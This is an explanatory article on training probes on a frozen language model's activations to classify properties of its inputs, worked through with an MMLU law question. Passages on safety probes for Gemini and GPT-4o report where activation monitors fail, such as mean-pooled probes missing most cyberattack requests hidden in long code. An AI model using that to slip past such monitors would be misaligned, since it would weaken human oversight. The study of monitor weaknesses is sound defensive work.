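# Reusing a language model's activations to classify other properties of its inputs

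## What activations are and what it means to reuse them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To do this, it computes a very large number of intermediate values called activations, each of which is a number or a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The software normally discards activations after use, but whoever runs the model can save them. A second, much smaller program can then learn to use them to predict something the model wasn't asked to predict, such as whether a question concerns law or medicine.

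The smaller program is a probe, a classifier trained on the activations of a model whose weights are kept fixed. Researchers first built probes to study how neural networks work internally, but probes can also be used to classify a model's inputs. The model already computes the activations when it processes the text, so running a probe adds very little computation.

### One law question, from text to answer

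*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test assembled from practice exams and other free online material. In one question, a salesman called Seller ignores a sign warning off salesmen and trespassers, drives towards Hermit's house, and is hurt when an explosive charge buried in the driveway goes off. The test-taker must decide whether Seller can recover damages from Hermit. One of the four options is no, because the sign was warning enough.

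Software first cuts the story into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the story has 200 tokens. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which are blocks of computation that share a design but have different learned weights. In a transformer, the type of model most current language models are, each layer mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, a step called attention, and then transforms the result with a small network. The layer adds its output to a running total that later layers build on. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes layers that "read from and write to a shared residual stream".

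A hidden state is the vector that a model holds for one token after one layer. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers each. A 200-token exam question would produce 8,000 hidden states in that model, or about 41 million numbers.

These states can reflect different amounts of the input because attention in such a model runs only from left to right. The state at any position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. The state at the word "encyclopedia" would be the same if the story ended in a sale instead of an explosion. Only the last token's state can reflect the whole question, which is one reason Sahoo and colleagues saved it, though the choice of layer and token involves trade-offs.

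Prefill is the stage in which the model processes the whole prompt before producing its first new token. All 200 positions go through the layers in one pass, so the hidden states of the question exist before the model has written anything. With a multiple-choice question, little is left to do after prefill. Hendrycks and colleagues ended every prompt with "Answer:" and took as the model's answer whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the next token.

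The primary task is the one the model was doing when it produced the activations, here choosing among the four options. The question's subject, law, is an auxiliary property, meaning a property of the input that the primary task does not require the model to report. The letter D does not indicate the subject. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this setup with two functions. The original model f maps an input x to an output, and the probe g maps f's internal representation of x at some layer to a different property z. Each function has its own training data, and f can be trained without considering z.

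The label z has to be supplied, and for subjects it usually comes from MMLU, whose 15,908 questions fall into 57 subjects with at least 100 test questions in each. Three of the subjects are law (professional law, international law and jurisprudence), and several are medical. "Subject" here means the field of knowledge assigned to a question in the dataset, mostly according to where the question came from. The professional medicine questions, for example, come from practice material for the United States medical licensing exam, so their label also reflects that exam and its style. In the original set-up, Hendrycks and colleagues also began each prompt with a line naming the subject. A probe trained on activations from that prompt could succeed by detecting the name, so the line has to be removed for the results to be meaningful.

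### The linear probe

A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. For a hidden state h, it computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a grid of weights with one row for each subject, and b holds one constant for each subject. Multiplying a subject's row by h and adding its constant gives that subject's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If law and medicine are the only subjects, and law scores 2 and medicine scores 0, law gets a probability of about 88 percent.

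Training changes only W and b, while the language model stays frozen. The experimenter collects hidden states from questions with known subjects, and an optimiser adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct subject. For law against medicine in Qwen3-14B, the probe has 10,242 parameters to learn, compared with the model's 14 billion. Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that the problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

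The model stays frozen while the probe is trained, because otherwise the probe might find a property that its own training had put there. Alain and Bengio, who gave probes their name, compared them to thermometers. They attached probes at many depths in image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a well-known network, the probe's error fell from 94 percent after the first block of layers to 31 percent after the last. Their probes predicted the same set of classes as the network, but they noted that probes could be trained on any other set of labels.

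Language researchers had arrived at the idea by a different route. Belinkov traces it to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) applied it to sentence embeddings, which are single vectors standing for whole sentences. They trained classifiers to predict a sentence's length, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. The simplest embedding was an average of the sentence's word vectors. Although averaging isn't designed to record length, a classifier using this embedding picked the right one of eight length brackets 45 to 65 percent of the time, against 20 percent for always guessing the most common bracket. This is probably because averages over more words tend to lie closer to zero, so the classifier can infer length from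 the size of the vector.

### Why the subject would be there

Length got into those vectors by an accident of arithmetic. For subject there is a better reason, and it lies in what language models learn to do. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, start from a theorem about sequences whose order does not matter. For such a sequence, the probability of the next word satisfies

p(next word | words so far) = ∫ p(next word | θ) p(θ | words so far) dθ

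where θ is a hidden description of what generated the words, for instance a mixture of topics. The right-hand side amounts to working out which topics the text is probably about, then predicting what such topics would produce. A model that predicts the left-hand side well is behaving as though it had done this inference. After "trespassers", "prosecuted" and "damages", legal vocabulary becomes likelier, and a predictor that has registered "this is law" has a compact way of exploiting that.

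Word order matters in language, so the theorem does not strictly apply. The argument is that topic depends little on order, so the approximation may hold for topic even though it fails for grammar. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running a standard topic model, which sorts documents by their vocabulary, on Wikipedia articles. They then trained linear probes to predict the topic model's output from language models' states. With 20 topics, the probe on the best model identified the leading topic 88.5 percent of the time. A probe on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights reached 58.1 percent, and guessing would be right 5 percent of the time.

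Training accounts for the difference between 58.1 and 88.5. But 58.1 is high for an untrained network, and it shows how much the words alone reveal about a topic. The labels also favour word-based classification, because the topic model that produced them uses word counts. In a companion experiment on artificial text, simple word vectors trained together with the probe did slightly better than the transformer's states. As a control, Zhang and colleagues probed transformers trained on text from one set of topics for the topics of text generated from another set. The probes performed well only on the kind of text the model was trained on, which would be odd if the states just recorded which words appeared.

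### Decodable, easy to decode, and used

When a subject probe succeeds, people may say that the model "knows this is a law question", which combines three claims. The first is that the subject can be decoded, meaning that some classifier, however elaborate, can predict it from the hidden states. The second is that it is easy to decode, so that a weighted sum and a modest number of labelled examples are enough. The third is that the model uses it, so that changing the information about the subject in the hidden state would change the answer about Hermit's liability. A linear probe with good accuracy on new questions supports the first two claims but does not show whether the third is true.

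In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a network's activations can encode a property that doesn't help with its task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. Probes on the networks' sentence vectors could still tell past from present 78 to 83 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Probes did about as well on networks trained on the same amount of mixed-tense text. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When networks started with random word vectors instead, the probes were only 60 to 63 percent accurate.

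Those networks were small and predate today's language models, but later studies also found differences between what probes can decode and what affects a model's output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties from a model's representations and found that high probe accuracy did not indicate whether the model relied on them. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between concepts and their parent categories could be linearly decoded in four recent models, but in one of them, Qwen3-14B, editing the relation often had little effect on the words predicted. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models that count objects, where swapping some middle-layer states flipped the model's answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

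A classifier that sorts questions into law and medicine is equally useful to someone who only wants the label, whether or not the model uses the subject to answer the question. But anyone who wants to explain the model's answer, or to remove the subject from the activations without damaging that answer, needs to know whether the model uses it. Finding out requires interventions that a probe does not perform.

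### No more than the text

How much can a hidden state hold about the subject in the first place? Information theory gives a firm ceiling. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how far learning X reduces one's uncertainty about Y, on average, in bits. If Y is the subject and law and medicine are equally common, it can be at most one bit. Let X be the text and h a hidden state. The frozen model computes h from X and from nothing else about the question, and the data-processing inequality then says

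I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; X)

A hidden state computed from a text holds no more information about the subject than the text does. The model's weights are the same for every question, so they carry no evidence about which subject this one has, even though the model learned a great deal of law in training. That training helps the model bring out evidence that was already in the text.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, concluded from this that if different sentences always produce different states, no information is lost either, so the two sides are equal. Measuring how much information a representation holds is then pointless, because the answer is known beforehand. They assumed this condition, which Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved for standard transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*.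 With probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts give different last-token states, and training does not undo this. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. Deliberately rounding the numbers can break the guarantee, but equality is about right in the ordinary case.

So a probe's accuracy cannot be a measure of how much information is there. It shows how accessible the information is. Alain and Bengio have a good picture of the difference, in which a photograph of a lion sits beside the same file printed as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much, and only the photograph would save anyone's life. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn the thought into a definition. Fix a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones. The usable information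 is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

which is the smallest average prediction error (as cross-entropy) that the family can reach without seeing X, minus the smallest it can reach with X. When V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. When V is restricted, computation can raise it. Decrypting a message adds nothing in Shannon's sense and makes all the difference to a reader without the key. A language model does something similar for a linear probe.

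There is no single agreed measure of accessibility. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. Many researchers prefer simple probes, but Pimentel and colleagues argue that anyone estimating mutual information should use the strongest probe available. They are right about estimating mutual information, but reuse depends on whether a classifier that takes little compute is good enough, which mutual information doesn't measure.

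Someone who has the text can classify it directly, so they would use a probe only because it takes fewer resources or is more convenient. But someone might have the states without the text. Nikolaou and colleagues mention that this could happen through a leaked cache, computation shared between parties, or a service that exposes intermediate representations. The upper limit on what that person could learn from the states is everything the text contained, so the limit offers no reassurance.

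Their algorithm, SIPIT, can recover the exact prompt from the model and one layer's states at every position. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the observed state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. The prompt could in principle be recovered from the last state alone, but they leave an efficient method for that to future work. A linear probe needs only labelled examples from the same model and a single saved vector to classify the question about Seller and Hermit as law, even long after the operator has deleted the question.

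## Capturing activations: layer, token, storage and cost

Anyone who runs a language model on their own hardware can save its hidden states with a few lines of code. The usual tool is a forward hook, a function that the software calls whenever a chosen layer finishes. The hook copies the layer's output to memory or disk without changing the model's answer. Several hooks can run during one pass through the model. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), which compares ways to turn many token vectors into one, captured three layers at a time.

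Whoever saves the states has to decide which layers and tokens to keep, often before knowing which property a later probe will predict.

### Which layers

The label "layer 16" is ambiguous because some software counts the embeddings that enter the first layer as layer 0, so a 32-layer model yields 33 sets of vectors. The hook can also capture vectors at different points within a layer. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) uses the whole layer's output, which includes the running total, rather than only what attention or the small network adds. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) argues that attention values, the vectors that attention mixes across tokens, capture a sentence's meaning better than hidden states do. A probe trained on one kind of vector won't work on another, and the software may not raise an error if the two have the same length.

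There is no standard depth either. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) probed several evenly spaced layers of a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI and got the best results about three quarters of the way through. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google used a layer halfway up. Agarwal tried three layers in each of three models and settled on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a layer two thirds of the way up Gemma-2-9B, and one halfway up Mistral-7B. Finding the depth at which a question's subject shows up requires experiments on subject itself. If the future use is unknown, it makes sense to save several layers spread over at least the upper half of the model.

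Training a probe on each of 32 layers and reporting the best test score will overstate how well the method works, because one layer will come out ahead partly by luck. Agarwal chose each model's layer on the training data, using a plain average of the token states, so that the choice could not favour the more elaborate rules being compared.

### Which token

For the question about Seller and Hermit, the obvious choice is the last token of the prompt, since only its state can reflect the whole story. Software usually processes prompts in batches and pads the shorter ones to equal length, so the last position may hold filler instead of the prompt's last token.

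It also helps to end every prompt with the same token, because a state partly reflects the token it belongs to. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong et al., 2025) trained a linear probe on the state at the blank line after each chunk of reasoning, to detect when a model had started repeating itself. Blank lines are common and mean almost nothing, whereas the meaning of a word like "Wait" could bias the classifier. In an MMLU prompt, the colon after "Answer" serves the same purpose.

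The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the states of all the tokens. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) argues that the last token is a bottleneck, because the model has to squeeze the whole text into one position, and that averaging avoids this. The average has its own weakness, which is that it includes many early states that reflect only the opening of the story. For a linear probe with weights w, averaging the states first gives the same score as averaging the tokens' scores afterwards:

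w · (h₁ + … + h_T)/T = (w · h₁ + … + w · h_T)/T

One averaged vector per layer is enough to train any mean-pooled linear probe later. The version of max pooling that keeps the highest token score requires storing every token's state on disk until the probe exists, because the probe determines which token scores highest.

Experiments disagree about which rule is best. Agarwal compared 19 of them on 17 properties of text, such as academic tone and hedging, using passages mostly 300 to 500 tokens long. Agarwal scored each rule by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best rule, one of several based on windows of tokens, averaged 0.780, while the last token averaged 0.764. The gap was wider on properties of medium difficulty, between 0.04 and 0.11. Every rule scored above 0.90 on the six easiest properties.

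In contrast, Tillman and Mossing found that averaging GPT-4o's states did substantially worse than using the last token, and that max pooling also lowered performance. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the last token did better than max pooling in every case, but the probe's weights had been fitted to last tokens and then applied to all the others, so the result shows only that such weights do not transfer well. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which had three tasks about companies' reporting, the last token did better on the environmental task and max pooling did better on the social and governance ones. It therefore makes sense to test the rule on the property at hand.

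Averaging fails most clearly when the evidence takes up a small part of a long text. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) inserted personal details into half of a set of documents of up to 2,048 tokens and trained probes to identify which documents contained them. A small neural network given one averaged vector was right 72 percent of the time, while two probes that could use individual positions were right on all 100 test documents.

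Kramár and colleagues studied a more extreme case, in which very large amounts of code surrounded requests for help with cyberattacks. A mean-pooled linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14 percent of short attacks and 99 percent of long ones. A probe that took the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3 percent of the long ones. Another, which relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens, missed almost none but flagged about 8 percent of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5 percent for the mean-pooled probe.

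Averaging activations across tokens probably works better for identifying a text's subject than for detecting hidden personal details, because exam questions are short and legal vocabulary appears throughout most of a law question. A long conversation that discusses law in only one message would be closer to the documents with hidden personal details.

A third option, attention pooling, learns how to weight the tokens. It gives each token a score q · h_t, where q is a vector trained along with the classifier, turns the scores into weights α_t with a softmax, and uses the weighted average Σ α_t h_t. *ReLope* (2026) notes that this adds only one parameter per hidden-state dimension, and that starting q near zero makes the probe begin close to a plain average. Results can vary with the random initialization, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026)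 averages the scores of three separately trained copies of the probe.

Training such a probe requires the states of all the tokens, but running it does not. Kramár and colleagues show that the weighted average can be updated one token at a time. If s is the new token's attention score, v the value the probe assigns to it, and Z the sum of eˢ over all tokens so far, including the new one, then

new average = old average + (eˢ / Z) × (v − old average)

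The software can discard each hidden state immediately after this update, so it only has to store two numbers for each set of attention weights.

### How much space the states take

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Each number normally takes two bytes. According to *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026), this is true even for models whose weights have been compressed further, such as Qwen3.6-27B-FP8. One hidden state therefore takes 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, or 8 KiB. A 100-token question has 32 × 100 = 3,200 hidden states, which take about 26 MB. The MMLU test set, as usually distributed, has 14,042 questions.

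| Vectors kept | Number per question | Size per question | Size for 14,042 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, last token (or mean) | 1 | 8 KiB | 115 MB |
| Every layer, last token (or mean) | 32 | 256 KiB | 3.7 GB |
| One layer, every token | 100 | 800 KiB | 11.5 GB |
| Every layer, every token | 3,200 | 26 MB | 368 GB |

A 100-token question is only about 400 or 500 characters long, so even the smallest option takes up more than ten times as much space as the question, and the largest more than 50,000 times as much.

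Disk space for a dataset of this size is cheap. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports storing 414 GB of datasets and activations with a commercial provider for less than $10 a month. Writing the data to disk can be harder. The study of reasoning models mentioned above accumulated about 3 TB, mostly hidden states, and saving them during text generation slowed it substantially.

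Training interpretability tools on hundreds of millions of tokens usually requires several terabytes of storage, according to *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for such training that compresses the activations in chunks. Long prompts also take up a lot of space. At the dimensions used here, one layer's states for a million-token prompt would fill about 8 GB. Kramár and colleagues found that training on prompts of up to that length cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations did not fit in their processors' memory.

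Instead of storing activations, one can run the model again each time a probe needs training. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations if the probe uses one layer, since that lets them try many probe designs quickly on modest machines. They say an earlier team advised recomputing activations because it used many layers, which multiplies the disk space and loading time.

### Using every token and layer at once

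A probe that runs during the model's forward pass doesn't need to store anything, so it can use the hidden states from every layer and token. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, built a probe that learns which layers and tokens to use instead of relying on a fixed layer and token. Their main model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has L = 28 layers and hidden states of d = 3,072 numbers.

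The probe first combines the token vectors within each layer into one summary, which gives 29 summaries, counting the embeddings as layer 0. It then combines these summaries into a single vector, which a linear classifier turns into a label. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried three ways of combining vectors and used the same one in both stages.

Direct pooling, the simplest method, takes the average or maximum of each coordinate. It has no parameters of its own, so only the final classifier's roughly 3,000 weights have to be trained.

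The second is a scoring gate. For input vectors xᵢ, which are tokens in the first stage and layers in the second, it computes

sᵢ = tanh(w · xᵢ),  α = softmax(s),  v = Σ αᵢ xᵢ

Each layer has its own vector w for weighting tokens, and another w weights the layers. That makes (L + 2) × d parameters, here 30 × 3,072, or about 92,000. Because tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, one token can count at most e² (about 7.4) times as much as another. In a text of 100 tokens, one token can receive at most 7 percent of the total weight, so the gate can favour some parts of the text but cannot single out one word.

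The third is multi-head self-attention, the mechanism that transformers themselves use. It turns each vector into a query, a key and a value, and computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d_head) V

so that the vectors can influence one another before the probe pools them. Here d_head is the size of the vectors in each of several parallel copies, called heads. To keep this affordable, the probe shrinks the vectors from 3,072 numbers to 96 before dividing them among the heads. The parameter count is (L + 2) × 4 × d × 96, or about 35 million.

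The main test was ToxicChat, a set of 10,166 prompts that people sent to chatbots, each labelled for toxicity. The score is F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that were toxic with the share of toxic prompts that the probe flagged. The table also gives the probe's F1 when trained on WildGuardMix, a different safety dataset, and its accuracy on a dataset of short texts labelled with emotions.

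| Way of combining | Parameters | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat F1 after training on WildGuardMix | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | about 3,000 | 73.5 | 53.3 | 69.2 |
| Scoring gate | about 0.1 million | 80.5 | 64.8 | 84.6 |
| Self-attention | about 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 | 87.7 |

A separate classifier with 780 million parameters, trained on ToxicChat, scored 82.2. The three variants ranked in the same order on two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

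Meyoyan and Del Corro attribute the gains mainly to learning where to read, and only secondarily to probe size. Their evidence is mixed. Versions of the self-attention probe with 18 to 283 million parameters all scored between 82.8 and 84.5, so size made little difference within that range. But the three variants also differ greatly in size, and the two smaller ones were very sensitive to the learning rate.

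An earlier method cut the same model off at one selected layer and trained a classifier there. It was slightly more accurate than the self-attention probe on two film-review datasets (95.8 against 95.2 percent, and 95.9 against 95.4), but did worse on emotions, at 82.2 percent. Using every layer seems to help on only some tasks.

All three variants lost between 11 and 20 points of F1 when they were trained on a different dataset from the one they were tested on. A probe moved from one dataset to another will probably lose a similar amount, whichever vectors it uses.

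### Reusing the part that drafts tokens

Some models come with another component that a classifier can use, a small module for speculative decoding. The module speeds up text generation by predicting the next few tokens, which the full model then checks together. In Qwen3.5 it is a single transformer layer that takes the full model's last-layer hidden states and token embeddings as input. While it predicts tokens, it keeps its attention keys and values for the whole text in memory.

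Zhang and colleagues' *Speculative Probing* turns this module into a classifier without changing it. The module normally combines the latest hidden state with the embedding of the next token. *Speculative Probing* replaces that embedding with a trained vector, called a soft prompt. The module attends over the stored text as usual and produces an output vector a. The probability of the label is then σ(w · a), where w is a trained weight vector and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The process can be repeated with more soft prompts, each step using the previous output. Only the soft prompts and w need training, about 8,000 parameters for one step on Qwen3.5-9B and typically 16,000 to 20,000 for the longer versions.

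Speculative probing did best relative to ordinary probes on tasks that require comparing distant parts of a text, such as detecting when a user's request contradicts the system prompt. On that task, using Qwen3.5-27B, a small neural network on the last token's state got 81.7 percent right, one step of speculative probing got 91.3, and the position-by-position probe from the Gemini work got 93.5. For classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, where most prompts were under 50 tokens, the same three methods scored 75.0, 76.2 and 77.8. With 500 test prompts, differences this small could be due to chance.

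Exam questions are short, and their subject does not usually depend on comparing one sentence with another, so a subject classifier would probably gain little from speculative probing. The approach makes more sense for an operator who already uses speculative decoding and wants several classifiers at once, since they can all share the same stored keys and values. Its performance also depends on the quality of the module. On MiniCPM4.1-8B, whose module was added after the model's main training, speculative probing was slightly worse than the simple last-token probe at telling branching from linear reasoning.

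### What a probe adds to the bill

A linear probe for all 57 MMLU subjects does 57 × 4,096 multiplications, or about 233,000. An 8-billion-parameter model does roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, or 800 billion for a 100-token question. By this estimate, the probe does about one three-millionth as many multiplications as the model.

The gap between classifier and model is smaller in measured time. Xie and colleagues found that a linear classifier took about 5 milliseconds, while three language models took 31.5, 39.2 and 41.1 milliseconds to process one token. The classifier took the same time whether the vector had 1,536 or 4,096 numbers, which suggests that most of the 5 milliseconds was fixed software overhead. Their classifier ran about once every 32 tokens, so they estimated that making the model wait for the result would add 5 / (32 × 39.2), or 0.4 percent, to the running time.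 Running the classifier alongside the model's next step removes the delay. A subject classifier needs to run only once per question.

Meyoyan and Del Corro's probes need more computation. Their model took 26.4 milliseconds to process a ToxicChat prompt and produce one token. Adding a probe raised this to 29.7 milliseconds with direct pooling, 30.9 with the scoring gate, and 40.3 with self-attention, which is about 50% slower than the model alone. The same delay would be a much smaller share of the total time for a longer answer. Running a separate safety classifier before the model took between 88 and 123 milliseconds in total.

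Kramár and colleagues argue that probes save money in a large commercial service. Checking every request with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of serving it. A probe reuses activations the first model has already computed, and they put its cost at less than one ten-thousandth that of a language-model classifier.

They also combined the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies the cases where its score is very high or very low, and Flash classifies the rest. One combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

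The argument holds only if the model was going to process the text anyway. Someone who wanted to sort questions without answering them would have to run the whole forward pass just for the probe, and a small text classifier might take less compute. The comparison also leaves out the cost of labelling examples, and the probe stops working if the operator replaces the model, because a new model's hidden states encode information differently.

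### Hidden states made for another purpose

When a model reaches "Answer:" at the end of the question about Hermit's driveway, its training has prepared it to produce one of four letters. *ReLope*, which predicts whether an answer will be correct, points out that the model computes the last token's state to generate the answer, and that nothing in that process is meant to make the probe's label easy to find. The same applies when the label is the question's subject, so a reused state may carry the label less clearly than a state from a model that had been given the classification task.

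Tillman and Mossing measured this difference. In unprompted probing, they gave GPT-4o only the passage and trained a linear probe on the resulting states. In prompted probing, they added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and a request to answer yes or no, then trained the probe on the last token of the full prompt. The tasks were to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages, to tell correct from incorrect answers to factual questions, and to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

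Prompted probes were more accurate than unprompted ones, especially when there were few labelled examples. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the instruction makes the model gather information about the property from across the passage and put it in the last token's state. Prompted probes also matched or beat unprompted ones in all four comparisons that trained on one kind of text and tested on another, such as English and then other languages. Using the model's yes-or-no answer worked well too, but both kinds of probe did better with enough training data.

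Adding an instruction means that the states no longer come from ordinary inference. A user who asks about Hermit's liability does not add "Which subject is this?", so the operator has to run the model on extra text. If the instruction comes before the passage, the model must process the whole passage again for each property. Putting the instruction after the passage avoids this, because attention runs only from left to right and the passage's states are therefore the same for every property. For a 100-token passage and ten properties with 20-token instructions, placing the instruction first means processing 10 × 120 = 1,200 tokens, while placing it last means processing 100 + 10 × 20 = 300. Tillman and Mossing found that placing it last was almost as accurate.

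In principle, an operator could add the instruction to the user's prompt while the model's keys and values were still in memory, and process only the 20 extra tokens. Tillman and Mossing first rewrote each conversation as plain text, which required a new forward pass. Someone who has only a saved hidden state cannot use prompting, because one vector from one layer isn't enough to continue the model's computation.

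Another way to improve on the last token without a prompt was to use a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that re-expresses an activation as a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. Probes that used each feature's highest value over all tokens generally beat probes on the raw activations. However, training the autoencoder took considerable computation in advance, and its probes did worse than those on raw activations in two of the four tests on unfamiliar text.

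Speculative probing falls between the two approaches. Its trained vector works much like the instruction, but only the small drafting module processes it, so the full model's states still come from ordinary use.

In *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) use the output scores that a model reserves for unused tokens to predict how good an answer will be and how long it will take. This adds no computation when the model runs, but they had to train the model to make the predictions, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The property has to be chosen before that training, so the method loses the main advantage of reuse, which is being able to classify properties nobody had planned for.

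### Choices that limit later reuse

Most mistakes in saving hidden states are quick to correct while the questions and the exact model are still available. Meyoyan and Del Corro measured 26 milliseconds per prompt for a 3-billion-parameter model, and at that speed rerunning 14,042 questions would take about six minutes. If the operator has deleted the text or can no longer run that version of the model, only the hidden states saved for the primary task remain.

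The most common restriction is saving only one layer. The layer that best predicts whether an answer is correct may not be the one where the input's subject is easiest to decode, and a probe on the saved layer can't recover information that was more accessible in another layer. Averaging activations across tokens is also irreversible, which rules out attention pooling, max pooling over token scores, and finding out which words the probe depends on.

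The average also includes everything else in the prompt. People who test models on MMLU often put five solved questions from the same subject before the real one. If the subject is law, both the average and the last token's state will reflect six law questions, while a user would have asked only one. A subject probe trained on them will therefore look more accurate than it would be on a single question. If you save the state after the model has answered, the last token is A, B, C or D, and the vector will also encode that letter.

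Anyone who uses a stored vector later needs to know the model version, the layer and how layers were counted, the token position, the prompt format, and which question the vector belongs to. Without knowing the question, they can't add subject labels.

The problem that is easiest to miss is that researchers often discard examples that don't suit their primary task. For their test of factual answers, Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. This gives clean labels for correctness, but anyone reusing the activations to classify the questions by subject would have no examples where the model's answers were a mix of right and wrong.

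Keeping only correctly answered questions is worse, because accuracy differs between subjects. If a model correctly answers 60 percent of law questions and 90 percent of medical questions, 1,000 of each are reduced to 600 law questions and 900 medical ones. Giving the law questions more weight restores the balance between the subjects, but the 400 law questions that were hardest for the model are still missing, so the probe is not trained on any like them.

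## Training and scoring a subject classifier

Suppose an operator wants to train a linear probe that assigns each of the 14,042 MMLU test questions to one of 57 subjects. The operator has already saved Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the last token of each question, at five layers in the upper half of the model, using prompts that left out the line naming the subject. The question counts in this example are real, but the scores are illustrative.

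With 4,096 inputs and 57 subjects, the probe has 57 × 4,096 + 57 = 233,529 parameters. That is more than 16 parameters for every question, so the probe can easily learn accidents of its training questions that do not hold for new ones. The usual procedure guards against this:

1. Attach a subject label to each saved vector.
2. Split the questions into training, validation and test parts.
3. Work out the scaling, and any reduction in dimensions, from the training part only.
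4. Fit a regularised logistic regression for each layer and each penalty strength.
5. Keep the combination that scores best on the validation part.
6. Score that one probe on the test part, once.

### Labels and splits

Matching labels to vectors by question ID is safer than matching them by position in a file. Software often sorts prompts by length before processing them, so labels read in the original order would be close to random. The terrible score would make that mistake easy to notice, but a shift of one position is harder to detect. If the file lists questions subject by subject, the shift mislabels only about 56 questions, those at the boundaries between subjects. The subject probe's score would barely change, but any other label attached in the same way, such as whether the model answered correctly, would be useless.

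Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU's split for testing language models, not for training probes. Outside the test set, there are only about 32 questions per subject, counting five development questions for each subject and 1,540 validation questions in total. The operator therefore divides the test questions into 8,426 for training, 2,808 for validation and 2,808 for testing.

The division should be random within each subject, so that the smallest subjects, with 100 questions each, contribute 60, 20 and 20 questions to the three parts. If the file were cut in order instead, with the subjects arranged alphabetically, the first 60 percent of the questions would include no professional law, and a probe trained on them could never predict that subject.

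### Near-duplicate questions

A random split gives a fair test only if the test questions don't also appear in the training set, and exam writers often reuse questions. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), which drew on a ministry's exams for teachers, found that in many years more than 30 percent of the questions also appeared in another year.

If a test question has a near-copy in the training set, the probe can classify it from memory. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 82 percent of new questions and all questions with near-copies. If 10 percent of the test questions have near-copies, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 100 = 83.8 percent, which is 1.8 points too high.

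It's unclear how many near-duplicates MMLU has. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) removed 4,423 of the 14,042 test questions using fuzzy string matching, which finds texts that differ by only a few characters. It cautions that a filter aggressive enough to catch every duplicate also removes other questions, so the true number is probably much lower. A dataset's official splits can also share questions. In TMMLU+, a Taiwanese benchmark, *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) found 136 of 20,160 test questions word for word in another part of the dataset. It sorted the answer options before comparing, so copies with shuffled options were counted too.

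Comparing only the questions, without their answer options, can make different items look like duplicates. *mR3* (2025), which removed overlapping questions from a multilingual version of MMLU, compared the question and options together because many questions are as generic as "which of the following is correct", with most of the content in the options.

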